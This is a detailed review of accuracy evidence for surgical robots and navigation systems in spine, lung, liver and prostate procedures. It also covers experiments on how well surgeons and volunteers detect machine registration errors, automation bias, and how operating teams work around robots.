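Most studies count grades A and B as clinically acceptable, but not all use the same cutoff. *Robot-assisted technique versus freehand technique for spine surgery* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) defines acceptable screws as grades A and B, but also as screws up to 3 mm outside the bone.

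The grade doesn't measure how closely the screw followed the plan. In a wide lumbar pedicle, a screw can be 3 mm off its planned path and still get an A, while a screw placed exactly as planned can get a C if the plan was bad. The grade also ignores direction, so a screw that sticks out of the pedicle by 3 mm gets a C whether it sticks out toward the spinal cord or away from it.

Some teams therefore also measure the distance from the plan. *Initial Intraoperative Experience with Robotic-Assisted Pedicle Screw Placement with Cirq® Robotic Alignment* covers the first 70 screws that one hospital placed with Cirq, a small arm that clamps to the operating table. The screws were off by an average of 1.9 mm at the entry point and 2.6 mm at the tip, and the worst tip was off by 7 mm. The team measured these distances in two dimensions, which can understate the error. The paper cites a series with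 another robot in which the average error was 2.6 mm in two dimensions but 5.0 mm in three. In that series, the error halfway along the screw, where the pedicle is, averaged only 2 mm, which helps explain how a screw can miss its planned end point by several millimetres and still get a good grade.

### Robot-guided and freehand screws

In an early randomized trial, surgeons placed screws more accurately without a robot. Ringel, Stüer and colleagues, in *Accuracy of robot-assisted placement of lumbar and sacral pedicle screws*, assigned 60 patients either to freehand surgery with X-ray guidance or to SpineAssist, a miniature robot that attaches to the spine. Of the 152 freehand screws, 93% were graded A or B, compared with 85% of the 146 robot-guided screws. The surgeons also had to switch to freehand placement for ten of the robot's screws.

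A newer robot did much better in a trial at three Chinese hospitals, reported by Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2025) in *Safety and accuracy of robot-assisted pedicle screw fixation*. In the 66 patients analyzed, surgeons placed the guide pins for the screws an average of 0.86 mm from the plan with the robot and 2.55 mm with X-ray guidance alone. The robot's figures correspond to an RMS error of about 1.0 mm, somewhat less than the 1.41 mm in the example error budget.

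The trial team measured the pins on X-ray images taken during surgery and did not report where the screws ended up. It also excluded patients with deformed pedicles or an earlier failed operation at the same level, who may be the hardest to treat accurately.

The published 95% confidence interval for the difference, 1.40 to 1.97 mm, is probably too narrow as well. It matches a calculation that treats all 344 pins as independent, but pins in the same patient share anatomy and often a registration. If each patient counted as a single observation, the interval would be about 1.0 to 2.4 mm, which would still clearly favor the robot.

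Meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, mostly favor robots too, though less clearly. Li and colleagues reviewed 22 of them. Robots placed significantly more screws entirely inside the bone in 12 of the 15 that examined this, and significantly more screws acceptably in 7 of 12. However, Li and colleagues rated 19 of the 22 low or critically low in quality. *Is robot-assisted pedicle screw placement really superior to conventional surgery?*, another overview, found that 7 of 18 pooled accuracy results favored robots, 9 showed no difference and 2 favored freehand surgery. These counts exaggerate the amount of evidence, because many meta-analyses include the same trials.

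For safety, the rate of badly misplaced screws matters more than the rate of perfect ones. *Accuracy and Safety Between Robot-Assisted and Conventional Freehand Fluoroscope-Assisted Placement* (2025) combined six studies that reported grades D and E, and found that the odds of a screw receiving one of these grades were about half as high with a robot (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.80). If 2 in 100 freehand screws were this badly misplaced, about 1 in 100 robot-guided screws would be. The paper is less reliable on perfect screws because its results favor robots but its discussion states the opposite.

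### Why screws miss the plan

One common cause of misplaced screws is skiving, in which the drill or its guide tube slides along the bone before the drill cuts into it. The back of a vertebra is uneven and often slopes steeply where the screw enters. A robot may not detect skiving, because the arm can be in the correct position while the tip slides. Ringel and colleagues suspected that skiving and the robot's attachment to the spine contributed to the errors in their trial, where most of the misplaced robot-guided screws had gone too far outward.

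*Assessing the Intraoperative Accuracy of Pedicle Screw Placement* lists other causes of skiving, including blunt drill bits, pressure from soft tissue and pushing too hard on the drill. It recommends sharp bits, high drill speed and light pressure on the drill. The guide tube, however, needs firm pressure against the bone to keep it from sliding, according to Pojskić, Bopp and colleagues (2025) in *Robotic-Guided Spine Surgery*.

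It is unclear how much of the problem is due to skiving. In *Pedicle screw placement accuracy of bone-mounted miniature robot system*, drilling errors, which include skiving, contributed to 30 of the 35 screws that surgeons had to reposition, and registration errors contributed to six. But Pojskić and colleagues cite a review of 13 studies that attributed 60% of failed screws to registration errors and 27% to skiving. The studies used different robots and may have classified the causes differently. The cause matters for pause rules, because checking the registration again would not reveal that a drill had slipped.

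A correct registration can also become wrong during the operation. Pojskić and colleagues describe a patient in whom the reference frame, which the tracking camera uses to locate the spine, may have moved unintentionally. The last screw was more than 6 mm outside the pedicle. A scan in the operating room revealed the error, and the surgeons replaced the screw with one in the correct position. The misplaced screw had not injured a major vessel or the lung.

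Even if the frame stays in place, driving in each screw shifts the spine slightly. The team therefore placed all the guide wires first, then began with the screws that could do the most damage, while the registration was most accurate. Of the team's 688 screws, 20 (2.9%) were graded D or E, but none of the misplaced screws caused nerve damage. Many of the patients had weak bone, tumors or infections, so a hospital with healthier patients might get better results.

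### Lungs that change after the scan

In robotic bronchoscopy, with a robot such as Ion, the clinician usually aims to sample a lung nodule, a small spot that may be cancer. The route comes from a CT scan taken while the patient was awake and holding a deep breath. During the procedure, the patient is under general anesthesia and a ventilator inflates the lungs, so their shape differs from the scan. Clinicians call this mismatch CT-to-body divergence.

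The mismatch is large compared with the targets. *Robotic-Assisted Bronchoscopy for Peripheral Pulmonary Lesions*, a September 2026 review, reports that nodules typically move by 5 to 15 mm. *Advanced Imaging for Robotic Bronchoscopy* cites at least two studies that found more movement in the lower lobes of the lungs than in the upper ones, with values above 20 mm. A needle aimed at the center of a round nodule 10 mm wide will miss if the nodule has moved more than 5 mm sideways.

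The navigation display can still show the target as reached, because it draws the nodule where it was on the scan. Clinicians often reach the target on the map in more than 95% of procedures but get a diagnosis less often, and the September 2026 review attributes most of the gap to the mismatch between the nodule's mapped and actual positions. A more precise robot would not help much, because it would still be guided to the position on the scan.

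Much of the movement comes from atelectasis, the collapse of the lung's tiny air sacs. Collapsed tissue takes up less room, so it pulls nearby structures, including the nodule, out of place. *Digital Tomosynthesis* notes that collapse can begin within minutes of the start of anesthesia, and that a high oxygen level makes it worse. Air is mostly nitrogen, which helps keep the air sacs open because the blood absorbs it slowly. If the anesthesiologist replaces the nitrogen with oxygen, the blood can absorb most of the gas in a blocked part of the lung, which then collapses. The bronchoscope can cause such a blockage.

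*Severity of Atelectasis during Bronchoscopy* reports the I-LOCATE study, in which more than half of the patients had collapsed tissue in the lower lobes after 30 minutes of anesthesia. Longer anesthesia and a higher body mass index were associated with more collapse. Collapse can move the nodule that clinicians are trying to reach. Clinicians often confirm that they have reached it by sliding a small ultrasound probe down the tube, but collapsed lung can also look like a solid nodule on ultrasound.

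Anesthesiologists can prevent some of this lung collapse. *Advanced Imaging for Robotic Bronchoscopy* describes a study of 50 patients that compared conventional ventilation with a protocol designed for lung navigation. The protocol included quickly inserting a wide breathing tube, giving a muscle relaxant, and using the lowest oxygen level the patient could tolerate. Patients on the protocol had markedly less collapse.

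The 2022 randomized trial VESPA gives stronger evidence. It assigned 76 patients to usual ventilation or to a strategy with less oxygen, higher pressure at the end of each breath, and a recruitment maneuver, in which the anesthesiologist briefly inflates the lungs at high pressure to reopen collapsed areas. Collapse occurred in 84% of patients with usual ventilation and 29% with the new strategy. The main outcome was collapse, so the trial doesn't show how many more nodules clinicians would hit.

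Hospitals may not need the whole protocol. *Relationship Between Navigation Success, Diagnostic Accuracy, and Ventilation Strategy* reviewed 224 procedures at an experienced center that got good results without following a strict protocol. The recruitment maneuver was the only part of the proposed protocols that its anesthesiologists always used. But the center also used advanced imaging during the procedures, and the review did not test the effect of ventilation separately.

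The anesthesiologist's choices affect how well the robot's spatial model matches the patient. If the anesthesiologist changes the pressure during the procedure, the nodule may move even though the robot has not. The clinician needs to know about the change and may need to rescan before using the needle.

### Scans overlaid on the liver

In keyhole liver surgery, software can overlay the tumor and blood vessels from a scan on the live camera picture. Surgical teams use the overlay to find tumors beneath the liver's surface, so it needs to be accurate deep inside the organ as well as at the surface.

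*Toward augmented reality in laparoscopic liver surgery using electromagnetic tracking*, published in March 2026, tested an overlay in 14 patients. The surgeons attached a small sensor to the liver so the overlay would follow the organ as it moved. To align the scan, they located three to six landmarks in each patient, mostly places where blood vessels branch. This took 11 minutes on average.

The overlay worked in 13 patients, with a mean target error of 6.3 mm and a standard deviation of 3.8 mm. That accuracy may be enough to show a surgeon roughly where to look for a tumor, but not to place a virtual boundary 2 mm from a bile duct. In the remaining patient, the team could not complete the registration and discovered only after the operation that the ultrasound probe had an incompatible calibration file. The failure prevented the team from using a bad overlay, so a slightly wrong calibration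 file that the software accepted would have been more dangerous.

Other liver systems have similar errors. *Augmented reality-driven organ deformation modeling*, a review from November 2025, cites a mean error of about 8.5 mm for another system with a sensor on the liver, and about 7.9 mm for a system in open surgery that used a depth camera and a model of how the liver deforms. It also cites an error of about 3.8 mm for a system that took new X-ray images during the operation, but this error was measured at markers around the lesions, so it is not directly comparable.

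Gas pressure explains part of the error, because surgeons inflate the abdomen only after the scan. In the animal trials of *The effect of intraoperative imaging on surgical navigation for laparoscopic liver resection*, overlays made from a scan taken during the operation were significantly more accurate than those made from an earlier scan. A new scan removes only some of the error, because marking points by hand also contributes to it. Alignment was 33% less accurate when it relied on points that clinicians had marked by hand.

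The sensor in the March 2026 study can follow the liver as breathing slides it up and down, but it can't track the liver's bending. The team judged by eye that the overlay stayed accurate during use, which is weaker evidence than repeated measurements at different points of the breathing cycle.

*In vivo estimation of target registration errors during augmented reality laparoscopic surgery* (Thompson, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) describes a display that lets surgeons check an overlay by comparing landmarks on the projected model with the same landmarks in the live video. A visible gap between them gives an estimate of the error in that patient, to whom an average from earlier patients may not apply. But surgeons can only compare landmarks that the camera can see, and the tumor may be several centimetres deeper.

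### A water jet in the prostate

AquaBeam, the water-jet robot for enlarged prostates, largely avoids the problem of an outdated scan. The surgeon passes the instrument through the urethra, without cutting the skin, and views the prostate with an ultrasound probe in the rectum. With both in place, the surgeon outlines the tissue to remove and marks areas to spare. The robot then moves the jet within that outline while the surgeon watches on live ultrasound. The jet runs only while the surgeon presses a foot pedal.

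The WATER trial, published in 2018, randomly assigned 181 men to this robot or to the standard operation, in which a surgeon removes the tissue with an electrically heated loop. Cutting took about 4 minutes with the robot and 27 minutes by hand. After six months, symptoms had improved by 16.9 points on a 35-point scale with the robot and 15.1 points with the standard operation, so the robot was at least as effective. Complications that met the trial's definition affected 26% of men in the robot group and 42% in the standard group.

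These results measure benefit and harm, and don't show how closely the jet followed the contour. The best indirect evidence of that is that 10% of sexually active men in the robot group lost the ability to ejaculate, compared with 36% after the standard operation. The surgeon's plan spares the tissue that matters for ejaculation, so the difference suggests that the jet usually avoided that tissue. It doesn't show how often the surgeon lifted the pedal because the jet or the prostate had moved.

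### An autonomous camera in Santiago

There is much less evidence on a recent autonomous camera. Xtalks' *AI in the OR*, an interview with the founder of the device company Levita Magnetics, describes a gallbladder operation at Clínica Las Condes in Santiago, Chile. The surgeon, Ricardo Funke, used the company's MARS robot with AI software that moved a standard laparoscopic camera to follow the operation. He could turn the automatic control on or off.

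This was the company's first gallbladder operation with the AI camera. It was not the first use of automatic camera control in surgery, because the Senhance robot already had a version of it. At the time of the interview, the AI software was still in development and not on sale. The founder said surgeons found operations smoother with it, but gave no measurements and said collecting them was the next step.

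For an automatic camera, accuracy mostly means keeping the instruments and the tissue around them in view. If the camera turns away at the wrong moment, the surgeon may injure something outside the picture. A useful trial would record how often an instrument left the picture while it was cutting, how often the surgeon took back control, and how long that took.

### From accuracy to patient benefit

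A more accurate screw should be less likely to injure a nerve, but such injuries are too rare for most trials to detect a difference. Pojskić and colleagues cite a review in which 32 of 5,654 patients, or about 0.6%, needed another operation because a misplaced screw had caused new nerve problems. A trial would need more than 8,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a robot that halved this rate. Jiang and colleagues studied 66 patients. Eleven patients in their robot group and ten in the other had adverse events, but these were mostly problems such as vomiting, fever and pneumonia, which have little to do with pin placement.

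Larger differences in accuracy can also have little visible effect on patients. In *A Retrospective Cohort Study Comparing Robot-Assisted and Conventional Fluoroscopy-Guided Pedicle Screw Placement*, 93% of patients in the robot group had perfectly placed screws, compared with 79% in the conventional group. Two patients in the robot group and four in the conventional group needed surgery to correct a screw, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

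The 2025 meta-analysis that found fewer severe misplacements also reports fewer complications with robots. Its abstract gives an odds ratio of 0.28 for corrective surgery, but its results section gives the same figure for all complications, so it is unclear which of the two fell.

*Robot-assisted spinal surgery* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports moderate confidence that robots generally improve or preserve screw accuracy, but low confidence in the evidence on complications. It found no consistent advantage in patient-reported outcomes such as pain and function. This may be because freehand screws are often already placed well enough that moving them another millimetre closer to the plan makes no difference the patient can feel.

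### What the trials leave out

Accuracy figures can look better when researchers leave out the operations in which surgeons gave up on the robot. Pojskić and colleagues abandoned the robotic arm in nine cases, most often because of ergonomic problems. In one obese patient, for example, the arm could not reach the right angle for a screw. They left these screws out of the accuracy results. If a team planned 100 screws with a robot, abandoned it for 5, and placed 93 of the other 95 well, the published success rate would be 98%, but the team would have used the robot successfully for only 93 of the 100 planned screws.

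How a study defines reoperation can have a similar effect. Lee, Buchanan and colleagues (2021), in *Do robot-related complications influence 1 year reoperations and other clinical outcomes*, followed 320 patients and reported no reoperations for misplaced screws within a year. But they counted only operations during a later hospital stay, and four patients had already returned to the operating room during their first stay to have a screw removed or replaced.

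Surgeons in the same study abandoned the robot in eight patients (2.5%), three of them because of registration errors. The true rate of abandonment is unknown, according to the paper, because studies rarely report it. Patients with a robot-related complication lost an average of 324 ml of blood, compared with 78 ml for the others. Surgeons may be more likely to abandon the robot in operations that are already difficult, so the robot may not have caused the difference.

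Abandoning the robot can also be the right decision, for example when a surgeon notices a bad registration and finishes by hand. Pause rules exist for such cases. Trials should therefore report them separately, with the reason, and not simply count them as failures or leave them out. *Robotic-Assisted Spinal Instrumentation from C1 to S1*, a British series from July 2026, shows that a hospital can do this with a checklist. Surgeons abandoned the robot in 2 of the 39 operations with a record. The team also recorded whether the robot drifted, skipped a planned path or had an inaccurate registration, and found none of these problems in 48 or 49 operations. However, the hospital did not grade the screws, so its record of problems can't be compared with measured accuracy.

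Near misses and pauses are harder to find in the trials. Jiang and colleagues counted how often surgeons had to change a planned path, but did not count pauses. In *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, about a quarter of the reports on two widely used robots described imprecision that someone noticed before placing the screw. If the surgeon then placed the screw correctly by hand, a trial that graded only the screw's final position would record a success.

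## Experiments on whether surgeons notice machine errors

If a surgeon notices before drilling that the robot is aimed at the wrong spot, the patient is usually not harmed. Many of the safeguards described so far rely on people noticing such errors, because they end with a person approving a registration, a plan or a restart. Several experiments have tested how well people do these checks, though many of the participants were engineers, students or other volunteers, not surgeons.

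### Judging whether a scan is aligned

A group at Johns Hopkins University has studied how well people judge 2D/3D registration, the alignment of a scan with X-ray images. Nobody knows the true alignment during an operation, so the software can't check its result against it. *A thorough review on Deep Learning approaches to 2D-to-3D Registration* (2026) found that none of the 41 methods it covered estimates uncertainty in an individual case. Users therefore depend on checks of how similar the images are, and on looking at the result.

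In *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery* (2023), Cho, Grupp and colleagues asked 22 people to judge simulated misalignments on 12 X-ray images of the pelvis. They compared three displays that drew the bone's outline over the real X-ray at the position the software had calculated. One showed only the outline, another added circles around areas where it might not match the X-ray, and the last added arrows from the outline to features that might fit better.

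People did better than chance with all three displays. When the researchers applied the same error limit to every display, accuracy was highest with the arrows, at 65.1%. When they chose a separate limit for each display, it was highest with the circles, at 70.4%. The extra cues helped, but it is unclear from this experiment which cue is better.

An accuracy of 70% is too low for the last check before drilling. If 50 of every 1,000 alignments at a hospital were bad, a checker who was right 70% of the time about good and bad alignments alike would let 15 bad ones through. The checker would reject the other 35 bad ones but also 285 good ones, so only about one rejection in nine would be justified.

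Some of the errors may come from not looking carefully enough. In *Misjudging the Machine*, Cho, Taylor and Unberath tracked people's eyes as they used the same three displays. Judgments were more accurate when people looked longer and more often at the areas where the images did not match. This doesn't prove that telling people to look longer would help, since careful people may both look longer and judge better. The eye-tracking data also cover only 10 of the 22 participants, because the tracker failed for the rest.

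### Realistic stakes

People might also take more care if a mistake seemed to matter. In *Feeling the Stakes*, Cho, Wu and colleagues trained 21 university volunteers in an office to check the alignment of a single vertebra. They then randomly assigned each volunteer to check six more cases in either the same office or a mock operating room. When a volunteer accepted an alignment in the mock operating room, a robot moved a needle toward a draped dummy; in the office, a message appeared on the screen.

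The researchers excluded three people whose answers about the setting did not match where they had been, leaving nine in each group for the analysis. Volunteers in the mock operating room clicked about twice as often on the interface that let them show the overlay. They reported being more careful and thought their decisions had a greater impact, but they did not feel more responsible for the outcome.

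Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 70% in the office, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 percentage points worse to about 20 points better, so the experiment could have missed a useful improvement. Still, the task remained difficult despite the extra effort, and even a conscientious checker can miss a misalignment that the X-ray doesn't show clearly.

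### A second opinion from AI

Cho and colleagues described an automated check in 2025 that was right 76% of the time, and tested whether it could help people judge alignments. Five people with engineering backgrounds judged 12 alignments alone, 12 with the model's verdict, and 12 with the verdict and an explanation. The explanation included a heat map of the image areas that most influenced the model, and showed whether the verdict was certain.

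Half of the verdicts in the experiment were wrong so that the researchers could see how people dealt with mistakes. They then weighted the results to reflect how often the model is wrong in the full test set. About 72% of the alignments in that set were bad, so someone who rejected every one without looking would be right about 72% of the time. The table includes this figure for comparison.

| Who or what decides | Correct judgments |
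|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% |
| Person with the model's verdict and an explanation | 68% |
| Person with the model's verdict | 71% |
| Reject every alignment | 72% |
| Model alone | 76% |

People usually judged well when the model was right but struggled to overrule it when it was wrong. They would have scored 76% by always accepting its verdict, so they must also have rejected some correct verdicts. In 100 typical cases, the model gives 76 right verdicts and 24 wrong ones. A supervisor who wrongly overrules one in ten of the right verdicts loses about eight correct answers, and has to catch about eight of the 24 mistakes to match the model's score.

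Accuracy is also a poor measure of safety here. A surgeon who rejected every alignment would never approve a bad one, but no operation could go ahead. Experiments should therefore report wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately.

The explanations made people trust the model more and rate it as more helpful, but didn't make them more accurate overall. The drop from 71% to 68% means little, because if each set of 12 contained three alignments of each type, one participant changing one answer could move the weighted score by 3.6 points. The rise in trust is more worrying, because a supervisor who trusts a model more without getting better at spotting its mistakes may check it less.

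### How well uncertainty tracks real error

Part of that explanation came from conformal prediction, the method that lets the model return both answers when it is uncertain. The researchers set it so that the correct answer should be among those returned at least 90% of the time. A model that always returned both answers would meet this guarantee but be useless, and the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble those used to set the threshold.

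An error estimate in millimetres can fail for the same reason. Software that predicts its own registration error needs a correction factor, which engineers fit on images where they know the true error. Xiang found that the factor was 0.49 on images from one widely used X-ray simulator but 3.65 on real X-rays. With the simulator's factor, the predicted error range covered the true error in only 39% of real alignments. A surgeon shown that range would have trusted it far too much. Xiang therefore added more realistic noise to the simulated images in later experiments.

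In soft tissue, the error varies from place to place, and software can produce an uncertainty map showing where the match is less certain. The map is useful only if the error is larger where the uncertainty is higher. *Are Registration Uncertainty and Error Monotonically Associated* (2019) raised the question of whether this is true in brain surgery.

Later work suggests that uncertainty and error are related, but not closely enough to treat an uncertainty map as a measurement of error. *Uncertainty Estimation for Pretrained Medical Image Registration Models* (2025) found a consistent correlation between them across three models and four anatomical structures. *Recursive Uncertainty-Gated Image Registration for Learning-based Algorithms* (2026) compared the most uncertain fifth of each heart image with the fifth that had the largest errors. These areas overlapped by 51% in one dataset and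 61% in another, compared with 20% expected by chance. The overlap rose to 80% and 89% when areas within three pixels of each other were counted, so many of the uncertain areas that missed the largest errors were still close to them.

The relationship between uncertainty and error can also vary between neighboring organs in the same patient. *An Uncertainty Estimation Framework for Dose Accumulation in Adaptive Radiotherapy* (2026) studied nine patients with cervical cancer, whose organs shift between radiation treatments. The average correlation between uncertainty and alignment error was 0.63 for the treatment target and 0.66 for the bladder, but below 0.3 for the rectum. A correlation of 0.66 explains about 44% of the variation in error, and one of 0.3 explains 9%. A surgeon who had learned to trust an uncertainty map around the bladder would be wrong to rely on it near the rectum.

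### Uncertainty maps in brain tumor surgery

Brain surgeons could use these maps because brain shift can invalidate the scans used for navigation, as Geshvadi (2025) notes in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Image-Guided Surgery*. A map could show which parts of the scan are still usable near the tumor, so the surgeon wouldn't have to ignore the navigation altogether because of one bad area.

Geshvadi, Dorent and colleagues, in *Optimizing registration uncertainty visualization to support intraoperative decision-making during brain tumor resection*, built software that can show the same registration uncertainty in many ways. Six clinicians and three computer scientists tested it by playing a game that imitates decisions about how much tumor to remove. The surgeons preferred displays that emphasized the uncertainty near the tip of their probe and wanted it as a number in millimetres.

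The preference for millimetres makes sense, because a surgeon can compare "4 mm" with the distance to a blood vessel. A color needs a key. In an example from the 2019 paper on uncertainty and error, red marks areas of low uncertainty, and a hurried surgeon could easily read it as high. But an exact-looking number can also mislead if the software has calibrated it badly, as Xiang's result shows. The published findings from the game cover what the players liked and how they interpreted the displays. They don't show that any display made operations safer. The team planned to test the best candidates during surgery.

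The position of a display affects what surgeons watch. *How different augmented reality visualizations for drilling affect trajectory deviation* (2023) compared five ways of showing the planned path for a spinal screw in a headset. When the picture appeared slightly to one side of the bone, participants spent only about 20% of their time looking at the area where the drill would enter, so a surgeon using such a display may not notice if the drill slips.

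### When the machine's answer is wrong

Automation bias is harder to measure than poor eyesight or a poor display, because the experimenter has to show that people would have done better without the machine's advice. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that surgeons may passively accept a wrong recommendation, but it reports no experiment. The alignment study comes close to testing automation bias in a surgical task, but it involved only five engineers. Researchers have run larger experiments in radiology.

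*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
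|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Requiring a senior surgeon to supervise a robot may therefore reduce automation bias without removing it.

Another radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a much smaller effect. Participants gave their own interpretation before they saw the AI's. Correct feedback then raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. The experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but committing to an answer first may have protected some participants. A surgical team could easily try this by having the surgeon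 point to the planned entry point on the patient before the robot shows its own.

There is also some evidence from surgeons, though it concerns written advice. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex heart-surgery cases. The surgeons then saw experts' reference answers and could change their ratings. They changed 7.6% of the ratings from favorable to unfavorable, and only 2.6% from unfavorable to favorable. Leon and colleagues concluded that the surgeons had too readily accepted reasoning that was plausible but wrong. But the surgeons may also have deferred to the experts, so not every change was necessarily a correction.

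None of these tasks has the time pressure of an operation. The machine errors in them are also far more frequent than a usable surgical robot's would be. The radiologists saw wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases and still followed many of them. A surgeon whose robot has been right for the last 200 operations has much less reason to be suspicious.

### Taking back control

After noticing an error, the supervisor must still stop the robot or take over in time. In *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human–Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2024) designed a drilling robot that keeps working only while the surgeon pays attention. The surgeon wears a headset that shows an enlarged model of the vertebra and tracks the surgeon's gaze. The surgeon also holds a control handle that passes on the force of the drill.

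The software measures the percentage of the last two seconds that the surgeon spent looking at the drill, the vertebra or other relevant objects. Above 90%, the robot drills by itself at 1 mm per second. Below 10%, it stops helping, so the drill advances only if the surgeon pushes the handle. Between these limits, the robot's help increases in proportion to this percentage. The robot resists sideways movement at all times.

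Chen and colleagues had three participants drill holes 30 mm deep in artificial bone under full robot control, full human control and shared control. Partway through, the participants had to do mental arithmetic on another screen for 20 seconds. The researchers counted any movement of the drill during this time as a safety risk. The drill moved least with shared control, which also required the least physical effort over the whole task.

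Much of this result follows from the experiment's design. A drill that advances at 1 mm per second whether or not anyone is watching would travel 20 mm during the distraction, so full robot control was bound to do badly. The experiment had only three participants, and it doesn't show that shared control made the holes more accurate or that participants would have noticed a robot drilling in the wrong direction.

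Eye tracking is still useful because it would detect some lapses that Saxena and Saxena's foot pedal would miss. But with a two-second window, the drill could travel roughly another millimetre before the system reacts to the surgeon looking away. Eye tracking also can't detect when a surgeon who is staring at the drill is thinking about something else.

Researchers have studied how people take back control from a machine much more in cars than in surgery. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took over sooner if they had already practised a takeover in the experiment, and if the warning used sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal. They took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something else. Surgeons would probably benefit from practice and audible warnings too, but the times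 from driving don't transfer, because a surgeon may need to find the instrument in the picture, work out which tissue it is holding and decide whether letting go is safe.

### Why some pairs do better than others

Help from a robot often improves performance in physical tasks. *Human-Robot Shared Control for Surgical Robot Based on Context-Aware Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2022) tested shared control on a research version of da Vinci. Shared control cut the distance users had to move the hand controls by about half, and the average task time from 45.7 to 39.3 seconds. In *Beyond Task Performance* (2025), 26 people drilled angled holes in wooden boards with four levels of robotic support, and their angle errors fell as the support increased. However, these results compare people who had more help with people who had less, so they don't show that a person and a robot together did better than a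 robot working alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Pairs tended to outperform the person when the person was better alone, but to do worse than the AI when the AI was better alone.

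The alignment study fits this pattern. The person and the model answered the same question from the same images. Alone, the person was right 55% of the time and the model 76%. If their mistakes were unrelated, at least one of them would be right in about 89% of cases. Together they were right in only 71%, because the person couldn't tell when to believe the model.

In the drilling study, by contrast, the surgeon and the robot had different jobs. The robot held the drill on its axis and supplied the force, while the surgeon's attention determined whether drilling should continue. Neither had to decide whose answer was right. The measures of success also differed. If unsupervised movement counts as a failure, a robot working alone is bound to do badly.

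Supervising a robot in keyhole surgery can resemble either task. A surgeon who approves a registration by looking at the software's own overlay is in much the same position as the engineers in the alignment study. A supervisor with another source of information can do better. The kidney robot's supervisor, for example, could compare each plan with the visible surface of the kidney, but not with the part of the tumor hidden underneath.

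## Studies of the operating team: surgeon, anesthesiologist, nurses and robot

The anesthesiologist, the bedside assistant and the manufacturer's representative often know things that the supervising surgeon does not. Whether this information reaches the surgeon in time depends on how the team works together. Most studies of such teams involve robots that the surgeon drives or guides by hand. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* found that researchers have paid less attention to how people work with robots that assist autonomously.

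### The specialist beside the robot

In *The Choreography of Care*, Vermeulen, Dwyer and colleagues (2026) report more than 80 hours of fieldwork in a hospital that uses Mako. They observed 15 joint replacements and conducted 10 interviews. In these open operations, the surgeon guides the saw and Mako enforces a virtual boundary. The team relied heavily on unspoken cues, negotiated who was responsible for what, and changed roles during the operation.

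A Mako Product Specialist employed by Stryker, which makes the Mako robot, attends every Mako operation. According to the *Surgeon* page of Stryker's training material, the surgeon approves the plan, controls the arm and directs the specialist. The specialist or a company team drafts the plan, according to the *Mako Product Specialist (MPS)* page. During surgery, the specialist operates the software, changes the plan at the surgeon's direction, and deals with faults.

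The division is less clear in practice. *The Choreography of Care*, CHI 2026 map's review of the fieldwork, highlights the finding that the surgeon remained accountable but temporarily handed control to the specialist during technical steps. The fieldwork covered one teaching hospital with its own staffing and unusually small operating rooms, so other hospitals may work differently.

In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration in Surgery*, Vermeulen, Caldwell and colleagues (2025) interviewed five specialists, who had each supported between 250 and more than 6,000 operations. One described pushing the robot, about 400 kg, up to the table, crossing the room to start the cutting sequence in the software, and going back to unlock the arm. The surgeon holds the saw, but the specialist carries out several steps that allow cutting to begin.

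The specialists were cautious about giving advice. One said that it was not their job to tell surgeons what to do. Another would suggest an alternative when a surgeon was struggling, but chose the moment and the words carefully. Surgeons trusted specialists they knew well and gave them more responsibility. A surgeon may therefore take a warning about a bad registration less seriously when it comes from a specialist they have just met.

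Interviewees also said that in very hard bone the saw vibrates and the arm stops, and that surgeons who push too hard get frustrated when it keeps stopping. If someone bumps one of the tracking markers on the bone, the team may have to redo the entire bone registration. A knock to the tracking camera once caused a half-hour delay. Some software faults require the specialist to restart the whole robot while everyone watches. One specialist described trying to look calm during such a restart, and that effort could make it harder to admit uncertainty.

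Another specialist noticed that new users watch the patient and need to be told when they have moved outside the boundary. Experienced surgeons mostly watch the screen and trust that it matches the bone. This is efficient, but if the registration is wrong, they may be slower to notice than a beginner.

These recollections suggest that hospitals depend on someone outside their own staff to recover from a fault, but they come from five people in one job, and surgeons or nurses might describe the same events differently. One specialist said that nurses at the hospital had little real training on Mako, so specialists taught them on the spot. Vermeulen, Caldwell and colleagues (2026) drew on ten interviews for *The Invisible Work of Robotic Surgery* and also found that recovering from breakdowns was part of the specialist's work.

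### Talking to a surgeon at a console

A Mako surgeon stands beside the patient, while a da Vinci surgeon usually sits several feet away, looking into a viewer that blocks out the room. Clanahan and Awad (2023), in *How Does Robotic-Assisted Surgery Change OR Safety Culture?*, describe how the surgeon misses the patient's monitors, collisions between the robot's arms, and colleagues leaving the room. The surgeon has to look away from the operation to see any of these.

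The console's microphone doesn't fully make up for this, because the speakers are often muffled. When two surgeons share a pair of consoles, the rest of the team may not hear what they say to each other. Assistants who mishear a request may load the wrong instrument, and those who spend hours at the bedside may lose track of the operation.

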